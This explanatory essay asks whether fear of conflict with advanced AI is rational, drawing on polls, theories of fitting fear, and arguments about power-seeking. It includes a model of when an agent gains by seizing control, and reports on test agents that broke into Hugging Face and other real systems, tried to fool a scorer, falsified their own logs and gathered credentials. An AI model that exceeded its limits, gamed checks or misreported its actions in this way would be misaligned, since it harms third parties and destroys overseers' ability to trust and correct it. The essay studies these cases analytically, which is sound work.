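# Is It Rational to Fear Conflict with Advanced AI? Judging the Risk, Comparing It with Human Threats, and Preparing

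## What a conflict with AI would be, and when a fear is reasonable

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might fight the people who built it is older than the technology. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that AI would eventually take control from humans. Less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. For a long time only people in the field had to take a view of such warnings, but as of late 2026 officials, company boards and voters have to as well.

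The immediate cause was a run of events in September 2026, which The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* describes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slower development and cautioned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through many steps, using tools and acting on other computer systems.) Days earlier, two former Anthropic safety researchers had publicly expressed their own fears, and in July agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In a post on 14 September, which RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes, President Trump called it a hoax "That AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World", though at about the same time he also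 acknowledged a need for some regulation.

Many Americans lean towards alarm about AI, though how many depends on the question. In October the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote about a poll in which 17 percent of respondents said of humanity's destruction by AI that "it is almost certain to happen", while another 46 percent, in Cato's words, thought it significantly or moderately likely. Those numbers match an online survey of 2,064 US adults that the London firm Public First ran for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it almost certain, 20 percent saw "a significant risk" and 26 percent "a moderate risk". Cato's paraphrase changes the meaning slightly, because people can see a moderate risk in something they think unlikely, as most homeowners do with fire. The timing matters too, since the survey ran while Amodei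 and Trump were making headlines.

It is also unclear how much of this worry is about AI as an opponent. In late September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which troubled them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous agents doing the harm.

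### What counts as a conflict

A conflict with AI is a sustained struggle in which AI systems and people use force, sabotage or coercion against each other to get their way. This is broader than war, which Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict for the sake of some goal. If AI agents disabled a power company's computers month after month to stop the staff from shutting the agents down, they would be in conflict with people even if nobody had died.

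Cato reports speculations by two unnamed employees of AI companies at a Bay Area conference. One forecast that AI agents would gain control of weapons systems and refuse human commands, which would be a conflict with AI under any definition. The other imagined swarms of agents taking hospital systems offline. Whether that is a conflict with AI depends on why the agents do it. If a criminal gang sends them, it is misuse, a struggle between people in which AI is a weapon. In 2025, Anthropic reported a case of misuse in which hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. The distinction matters because police, sanctions and limits on access can restrain human attackers in ways that they may not restrain an AI.

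Accidents are also different from conflict. An agent that wipes a hospital's records because it misread an instruction does real damage, but it isn't opposing anyone and doesn't resist being stopped. An agent that goes beyond its task, as the ones in July did, comes closer to conflict. That becomes a conflict if the agent keeps working against the people who try to restrain it.

Gradual dependence on AI involves no struggle. *Politico*, a report on the September poll in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, distinguishes a deliberate attack by AI from a danger it calls more immediate, which is people handing decisions to systems whose actions they cannot steer. This could still end in a loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control can therefore happen without a fight, and people might also win a fight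 and keep control. One kind of trouble could lead to another. Agents released by criminals might keep operating after the criminals lost control of them, and a society that relied heavily on AI would have more to lose in any later struggle.

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended, and many misaligned systems are merely irritating. A system is hostile when it aims to harm or overpower people, whether as an end or as a means to something else. A conflict does not require hatred, because a hostile system could be indifferent to people and simply need them out of the way.

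### Which AI could be a party to one

Goldstein limits the argument to AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have a roughly human level of power.

One reason to expect advanced AI systems to have goals is that companies want systems that do valuable work on their own, which means pursuing an end through many steps. Those goals may clash with ours because of how the systems are trained. Developers reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and whatever goal results is a by-product of that process rather than something they wrote into the software. The reward may be a poor stand-in for what the developers want, as when a system that should help customers learns to raise satisfaction scores. Or the system may learn a goal that fits the developers' intent in training but departs from it in new surroundings. Goldstein adds a more general argument,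 that almost any goal gives a system some use for power and resources. Much of the debate depends on this argument, and people dispute it.

Strategic reasoning is the ability to anticipate what others will decide and use those predictions in one's own plans. It draws on planning, understanding other minds, deception, and a system's awareness that it is an AI and of its own abilities. This ability separates an adversary from a hazard such as a flood, because an adversary would look for the weak point in a dyke and expect the defenders to reinforce it. Goldstein's evidence that AI had such skills included a 2024 study in which OpenAI's GPT-4 outperformed people on most tests of understanding other minds. That result is now old, and GPT-4 was much weaker than current models. The agents that broke into company servers in July 2026 carried out long chains of action against defences that other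 people had built.

Goldstein's theory covers moderate-power AI, a wide middle range of systems strong enough to have some chance of defeating human control but weak enough to risk losing. Systems much weaker than people might have clashing goals and still pose little risk. Vastly stronger systems fall outside the theory because the stronger side's losses from a fight shrink towards nothing as the gap grows. People who step on an ant-hill, for example, do not weigh up the ants' likely response. Reasoning about strategy stops being useful at that point, but people would be in more danger, even if "conflict" were no longer the right word. A system's power can also vary by task. Goldstein's list of what human-level systems could do includes cyberattacks, chemical and biological terrorism, and drone attacks, and a system might be formidable at one of these and useless at another.

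Goldstein gives two answers to the objection that wars need governments, which AI systems lack. AI systems might build something like a government in stages, first going on strike against the companies that employ them, then pooling research, and eventually setting up police forces and taxes. Or they might fight without one, as rebels do in civil wars, which account for most wars and war casualties today. The first answer relies on a long chain of conjecture, while the second assumes much less, since many copies of a single model acting together could cause a great deal of disruption without a government.

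### Three tests of a fear

In *Rational Sentimentalism*, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson hold that to be fearsome is to merit fear, not merely to cause it. On that view, a poll showing widespread fear of AI could not settle whether AI is fearsome. The answer depends on three questions that people tend not to separate in everyday talk: whether AI is dangerous, whether the fear is in proportion to the danger, and whether being afraid helps.

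The entry on emotion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger test with a shark. Fear of a shark swimming alongside you is fitting, because the shark is dangerous. If the shark is actually a realistic replica that harmless marine biologists are steering by remote control, the fear is no longer fitting, but it is still warranted, because everything the swimmer can see points to a shark. Everybody is in the swimmer's position with AI, because nobody can yet check whether future systems will turn on people. We can therefore fairly ask only that an official's fear, or lack of fear, be warranted by the available evidence.

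Mason, in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit*, holds that an emotion is fitting only if its object merits it and its strength is proportional to how far the object merits it. A hissing goose and an angry bear may both merit fear, but the bear merits more. Strength here includes how much the emotion occupies attention and drives action. Someone who correctly judges that a thing is mildly dangerous still fears it too much if they can attend to nothing else and will do anything to get away from it. Attention and effort can also be observed in organisations. One can check how much of a board's time and budget goes to a risk without asking how its members feel.

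Fear can also be too weak. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought human extinction because of AI likely, but only 6 percent placed AI among their two top issues, and a quarter of all voters did the first without the second. If they meant their answers, their concern is far too weak for the danger. But the title's "don't care" overstates what the survey can show. Some of those voters may think the danger is distant or that no politician can do anything about it, and some may have ticked "likely" without much conviction. Mason allows that a range of strengths of fear may often be proportional, and the range is presumably broad where the evidence is as thin as it is here.

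Whether a fear helps depends on its consequences and has no bearing on the other two tests. Mason borrows a standard example in which an evil demon threatens to torture you unless you admire something worthless. Admiring it would be prudent, but that would not make it any more admirable.

A fear can pass some of these tests and fail others, as fears of fire show. Someone who wakes to thick smoke and is terrified has a fear that is both well aimed and in proportion. But if that person panics, ignores the firefighter's directions and dies in a part of the house with no exit, the fear has failed the test of usefulness. Another person lies awake in every hotel for fear of fire. That fear is far out of proportion to the risk, but it may do some good, because the person always knows where the stairs are. A third person fits a smoke alarm, pays for insurance and thinks no more about fire. This person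 has prepared without being afraid, and is probably the best placed of the three.

People still dispute whether fear of AI is useful. Fear directs attention and can prompt people to find out whether a danger is real. In the encyclopedia's example, a nervous wedding speaker is led to ask how much the toast matters. Some campaigners demand that others be afraid. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* studies such demands and takes as its model the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who told the audience at Davos in 2019, "I want you to panic." Cato's writers think panic is already shaping policy, and they fear that governors will invoke sweeping emergency powers before any emergency exists. Both sides may be right about different effects of fear. It does some good when it prompts legislators to look for evidence, but it is likely to do harm when it makes them skip that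 step, even if the danger turns out to be real. Fear isn't strictly necessary for that search, as the example of the insured homeowner shows.

### Capability times intent

Analysts of war use a blunter tool for the danger test. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer on Cold War disarmament:

Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

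Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, perceived threat is zero if either one is zero. A friendly neighbour with a large army is not seen as a threat, and neither is a hostile one with no weapons. Singer wanted to reduce capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody. Greenhough notes that intent disappeared instead, with the fall of the Soviet Union. Defence analysts still use the formula.

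Both factors in the formula are uncertain for AI. Capability is hard to measure because, as Goldstein points out, steady increases in data and computing power can produce sudden jumps in ability, and the weapons in such a conflict would be new. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, found early signs of relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous".

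Multiplying capability by intent compounds the uncertainty in each. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst scores both from 0 to 1 and can say only that capability lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and intent between 0.01 and 0.5. The product then ranges from 0.002 to 0.4, a two-hundredfold spread, which is wide enough to justify anything from ignoring the threat to declaring a national emergency.

The formula does not account for accidents. An agent with no hostile intent scores zero but can still wreck a hospital's records. The formula also dates from the Cold War, when each side could only guess at the other's forces and purposes. The makers of an AI can influence both factors through the training they give it and the access they allow it, which no Cold War government could do with its rival's army.

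Intent remains the harder factor to judge. Analysts who study a foreign government can draw on its past wars, speeches and defectors. Researchers cannot yet reliably read an AI system's goals from its inner workings, and no AI has a history of wars from which to infer them. An estimate of an AI's intent therefore has to start with why it might fight at all.

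## Ask whether an AI would have a reason to fight

The best-known argument that an AI might turn on people assumes that the AI has a goal, not that it is angry or cruel. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, a robot whose only purpose is to play chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources regardless of anyone else's safety. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so staying on serves its purpose. A later post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), applies the same reasoning to gathering resources, which would help the robot play better, and to keeping its purpose, since a robot with a new purpose would play less chess.

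An agent pursues instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its purpose, because they help it reach other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a brilliant system could care only about calculating the digits of pi. He also claimed that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same few instrumental ones, which he calls instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in 2019 with the line "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes.

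It takes several steps to get from there to a fight:

1. An AI agent has a goal that takes time and resources to reach.
2. If people switch the agent off, change its goal or take its resources, the goal is less likely to come about.
3. So the agent has some reason to stop people from doing these things.
4. The agent understands its situation well enough to see this, and to see ways of stopping them.
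5. Force, sabotage or coercion looks like its best option after it has counted the costs, and nothing else that it cares about outweighs the gain.

Critics mostly accept that being switched off would interfere with most goals an agent might have, but they dispute whether this would give it a strong enough reason to use force.

Existing chess programs pose no such problem because they don't meet the condition about understanding. A chess program represents the board and the pieces, but not its power switch or the people who could turn it off. In the longer version of the argument, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the missing ability strategic awareness. A system has it if it can predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and if it uses those predictions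 in making its plans.

Carlsmith's full case has six premises: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build powerful agents with this kind of awareness; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in ways that matter a great deal; (5) this will grow until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. A conflict with AI doesn't require the last two, because it could do serious harm and still end with people in charge.

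Bostrom also warns against judging an AI by its good behaviour. An agent that wants only digits of pi may behave well because cooperating with people is the best way to get more digits. If its situation changes and it expects to get more without us, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal would be the same.

### What a takeover would be worth

The strength of an agent's reason to fight depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Saklakov (2026) models this simply in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An agent under human control earns a reward of 1 at each time step, and at each step there is some chance, p, that people shut it down for good, after which it earns nothing. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor, γ, for each step of delay. If γ is 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99 percent of a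 reward now, and a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent.

The agent can either cooperate indefinitely or seize control at once. Seizing control costs it a one-off amount C and uses up the first step, but afterwards it earns its reward for ever with no risk of shutdown. Adding up the discounted rewards gives:

Value of cooperating = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Value of taking over = γ / (1 − γ) − C

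Suppose γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per step. Cooperating is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.3. With no risk of shutdown it would be worth 100, so a 1 percent risk per step roughly halves the value of the agent's future. Taking over is worth 99 minus the reward the agent gives up to do it. The agent therefore does better by taking over if it gives up less than about 48.7, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward, to remove the risk of shutdown.

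The result depends heavily on the agent's patience. Saklakov calculates that when γ is 0.9 and the chance of shutdown is 10 percent, the agent will give up only about 3.7 steps' worth of reward to fight. When γ is 0.5 and the chance of shutdown is 50 percent at every step, the agent won't fight even if it lost no reward by doing so, because it cares too little about the future it would secure.

Saklakov also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. That puts the agent outside the range of moderate-power AI, which always runs some risk of losing. To bring it back inside, suppose that a takeover may fail, that failure is worth nothing, and that there is no other cost. Fighting then pays only if 99 times the chance of success is more than the value of cooperating. With a 1 percent shutdown chance, the agent needs to succeed more than about 51 percent of the time. The required chance moves a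 long way with the risk of shutdown:

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | about 9% |
| 1% | 50.3 | about 51% |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | about 92% |
| 0.01% | 99.02 | none is high enough |

An agent that people rarely shut down has a good future to lose, so it should fight only if it is almost sure to win. But an agent that expects to be shut down in ten steps has very little to lose, and fighting makes sense even with a small chance of winning. This is true even if the agent has no feelings about either prospect. People's conduct therefore helps set the agent's incentives, a point Saklakov develops in a second model, where people can strike first.

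These numbers depend on several assumptions, including that the agent earns the same reward after a takeover as before it. That might be roughly true of an agent that calculates digits of pi, but an agent that runs a company's customer service would have no customers left. If the reward after a takeover were half as large, even a certain victory without losses would be worth 49.5, slightly less than cooperating. But if seizing more computers doubled the agent's reward, a 26 percent chance of winning would be enough to make fighting the better choice.

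The model also assumes that the chance of shutdown stays fixed whatever the agent does. Real operators are less likely to switch off a system that is useful and honest with them, so an agent that wanted to survive could often do so by behaving well. The model leaves out milder options, such as asking people to reconsider, and assumes the agent cares only about its own reward. Saklakov's calculation shows that an AI could have a coherent motive to fight without malice, but we can't use it to estimate how often that would happen because nobody knows the right values to put in.

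### Whether machines would want to dominate

Critics including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that fear of conflict with AI projects human nature onto machines. In their view, the wish to dominate is a product of evolution. Our ancestors competed for mates, food and rank, and those who cared about winning left more descendants. These critics see intelligence as separate from that wish, so a machine could be very intelligent without wanting to dominate.

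Bostrom accepts much of this. He borrows the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines that showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women, as if aliens would find human women attractive. Bostrom adds that an AI could be stranger than any alien. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury and offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

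But the chess robot resists being turned off because it can't play chess while it is off, not because it wants rank. That reasoning doesn't depend on evolution. Omohundro had already heard the objection that the argument "only applies to evolved systems", and replied that it covers anything trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies. A company has no instincts, but it will still fight a lawsuit that threatens to close it.

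The objection does remove some reasons for fighting. People have gone to war over insults, revenge and prestige, and an AI without an evolved sense of honour might not fight over any of these. But evolution also gave us loyalty, pity and a concern for reputation, which restrain people who would otherwise gain from violence, and an AI may lack those too. Today's language models may also have picked up human motives, good and bad, from the enormous amount of human writing they learn from, much of which is about rivalry and power.

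### Whether most goals would lead to seeking power

A more technical dispute is over whether most goals would give an AI a strong reason to seize power. If nearly all of them did, developers would have to shape an AI's goals very precisely to make it safe, but they would have much more room for error if only a few did.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that power may well be useful to an agent that has it, but that doesn't mean the agent would try to get it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and build up an arsenal, because that would delay the milk.

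To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a rational, superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would do. It is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. In more complicated choices, it is slightly biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that offer more choices later on.

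Gallow shows that the last of these differs from a wish to survive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing opens up many more possible futures than stopping, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow also points out that "more likely" may still mean very unlikely. If you ask people to pick a number up to a billion, they choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false" but has "grains of truth".

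Other researchers have tried to prove that agents tend to seek power. The theorem that most later work builds on comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. They define the power of a position as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the position, R(s) is the reward for being in it, V* is the total discounted reward that the best plan would earn from there, and E is the average over possible rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

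The theorem then compares positions by counting the reward assignments that make each one best. Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and go to either of two rooms, and the three outcomes are assigned rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four. Staying on is best twice as often because it leads to more outcomes.

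Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about real systems from this counting, partly because the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense, and taking over the world is a further step.

Thorstad also offers a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states where the agent can wander about counting sheep but can never leave. Dreamland has more states than the rooms do, so by the same counting most agents should prefer to go there. If that is right, adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. But if a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states amount to much the same thing, then counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

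Thorstad's deepest doubt is whether we can predict what an agent will do by counting the ways values could be assigned to its options. Thorstad can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and would much rather help. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling Thorstad's values among the options would favour a crime. But Thorstad would be no more likely to commit one, because upbringing and moral learning did not assign those values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either.

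Saklakov claims that "for almost all reward functions" the best strategy is to prevent shutdown, and bases this on Turner's theorem. As Thorstad states it, the theorem shows only that at least as many arrangements of rewards favour staying on as favour shutting down, which is much weaker. In Saklakov's own model, the agent must take over to be certain of avoiding shutdown only because the model includes no other way to do so.

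Defenders of the argument have replied with a weaker claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another would and more, the agent loses nothing by taking it, whatever its goals. Survival usually meets this condition, since an agent that stays on can nearly always choose to do nothing. Most real choices don't, because each option makes some outcomes possible and rules out others. An agent that is content with nearly anything will want protection against the few outcomes it hates, while one that is hard to please will want a better chance of getting the few it loves. Unless we know which kind of agent it is, we can't say which option gives it more of the power it wants.

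Tarsney makes an exception for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power. Almost any goal gives an agent reason to want the ability to bring about almost anything, unless the agent is already doing very well or would have to give up a lot in the attempt. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and suffer badly when they overreach, Tarsney thinks the argument may have little predictive value. In the numbers above, too, whether the agent fights depends on its chances of winning and of being left alone. Tarsney adds that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and Gallow's objection to the word "most" doesn't apply to that worry.

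*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow with an argument that doesn't rely on random goals or any other assumption about how goals are distributed. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to any agent that persists in pursuing something, whatever that is. The paper concedes that this shows only the direction of a motive, not its size, and so gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

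Researchers still disagree about whether an agent would resist changes to its goals. This could matter more in practice than whether it would resist shutdown, if developers would sooner retrain a system than retire it. Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Both could be right, since an agent may often have a reason to do something that rationality doesn't demand.

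Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad notes that money is useful to nearly everyone, yet few people rob banks and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which want power but do not wipe out every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about foreigners. These are good reasons to doubt that extinction is the default, but weaker reasons to doubt that there could be a conflict, because states with no wish to exterminate their neighbours still invade them.

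### Goals that would not lead to a fight

An agent might also have a goal that gives it little reason to fight. A coffee-fetching robot needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* observes. Goals of wide scope are the ones that require survival and resources on a large scale. Bostrom replies that even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek more and more resources. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips might finish, then keep gathering resources to check its work ever more carefully. This happens only if the agent has nothing better to do and extra checking sacrifices nothing it cares about. A small penalty for each use of resources, or a rule to stop when the result is good enough, would prevent it.

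Saklakov uses an impatient agent to show why short horizons help, but notes that such an agent may be bad at long tasks. Companies want agents that can carry a project through many steps, so they will be under pressure to build more patient ones. A patient agent may still care only about finishing its project, which is much safer than caring about the indefinite future.

The remaining possibility is that the agent values people, or respects their right to switch it off. Saklakov's model defines an aligned agent as one so averse to takeover that it never gains by attempting one, and shows how strong that aversion has to be. For the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown, an aversion worth 49 steps of reward is just enough. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would have to be worth about 908 steps. An aversion strong enough for one agent could therefore be too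 weak for a more far-sighted one, unless it works as an absolute prohibition. Thorstad calls the general problem "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs any harm to people.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce agents like that. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Systems that learn from human writing don't seem to treat an instruction to cure cancer as permission to do so by any means. The older examples of misread goals, such as a simulated agent that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened, come from much simpler systems.

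Still, a refusal in conversation is limited evidence. A fraudster can know what people want without wanting it too, and the model had nothing at stake when Thorstad asked. Better evidence would be how AI agents act when they are partway through a task and can finish it only by getting around the people in charge.

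## Check what AI systems have done

Developers and testers published a good deal of evidence of that kind between July and October 2026. They described AI agents that broke into companies' computers, tried to trick a programmer into accepting harmful code, and sent the police a false tip. Nearly all of these agents were working on a task that someone had set them, which leaves open why they went so far. There are four ways to read such a case:

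- The agent is overreaching. It pursues its assigned task by means that the people in charge didn't intend and wouldn't allow.
- The agent is protecting itself. It acts to stay switched on, or to keep its goals from changing.
- The behaviour is an artefact of the test. Something in the set-up produces it, and the agent wouldn't do it elsewhere.
- The agent is hostile. It aims to harm or overpower people, whatever its reason.

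More than one can be true of the same case, since a badly built test may tempt an agent to overreach.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The largest incident began as a routine test of hacking skill. In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to keep each agent off the internet and isolated from the others.

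It failed at both. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found one another through shared software and turned it into a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

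In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers' log contained more than 17,000 events. OpenAI had warnings. On 27 June its staff traced odd network activity to an earlier run of the same test and saw no need to stop it. On 5 July they took a server offline because agents had gained administrator rights on it, but testing resumed two days later. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

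Accounts of the agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face differ. The technology news site The Decoder described the goal as stealing the test's solutions, and OpenAI's explanation is much the same. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents didn't need the solutions, because within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answer to any task. But the agents had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and reject any answer they had not earned in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have just submitted their answers.

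That finding rests on the agents' written reasoning, the text a model produces for itself as it works. The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and the solutions for about 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels closely.

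Either way, the agents were trying to pass the test, and the evidence for overreach is strong. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) remained unsolved by every model, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Training had taught them that this kind of behavior is rewarded. In one training exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original instead and earned its reward. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs behind the incident.

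The agents often recognised that they were out of bounds. One noted that the attack fell outside its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. Across all the records, between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

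The case fits the prediction of self-protection much less well. If staying switched on is useful for nearly any goal, the agents should have guarded their own runs. Instead, many volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances or crash them, so that other agents could learn from the result. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Some volunteers hesitated, and many thought their own attempt had already failed, so they were giving up little. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Ending a single run is also a much smaller loss than retiring a model, because other copies of the model carry on after the run ends.

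The AI model did, however, tag 66 of the 100 agents as interested in gaining shared computers or login details for general use. This is the resource-gathering that Omohundro predicted in 2008, though the agents' aim was a better test score.

The agents also worked to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records contain faked entries. The fakes that investigators found were small, easily spotted trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer. They also often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about deceiving people. These findings are only partly reassuring, because investigators depend on the same records that the agents were learning to fake.

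The records show no wish to do damage and occasional restraint. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but left them alone on ethical grounds. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. Once Hugging Face had shut them out, some agents told the board that they had lost access, or decided to wait, but others went back to breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

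The investigation had limits. The investigators had no access to the main model, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and some activity was missing from the data. There was so much text that they had to rely on AI to read it, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, but the investigators concede that they would have had trouble noticing if Sol had misled them.

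OpenAI says it responded by immediately stopping its most advanced models from running on research computers for any work that could execute code or reach the internet. In August, it announced that it had paused training for two weeks (Fortune, 2026). It also added monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run.

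### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced that in six of those runs, models had entered the systems of three organisations. An outside company had built the exercises, in which a model had to break into a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out of anything.

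Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three models that behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, recognised that it was real, and attacked it anyway in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers download from. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then decided that the target was real and stopped.

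At first Anthropic saw these incidents largely as an artefact. It argued that the models had good grounds for thinking they were in a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. In September it changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

It reached the new view by re-running Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record and changing the evidence the model saw. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the history behind it were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that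 no outsider would see the answer. Anthropic concluded that its models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on and were reckless about harm in pursuit of a task.

The other two models looked somewhat better, though not as good as they had in July. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had seemed to show good judgment by stopping, but it continued the attack in most of the re-runs, so the original result may have been luck.

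The mistake in the set-up therefore explains how the models reached the internet but not why Mythos 5 ignored the signs that it was online. Anthropic then built a simulated version of that exercise, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

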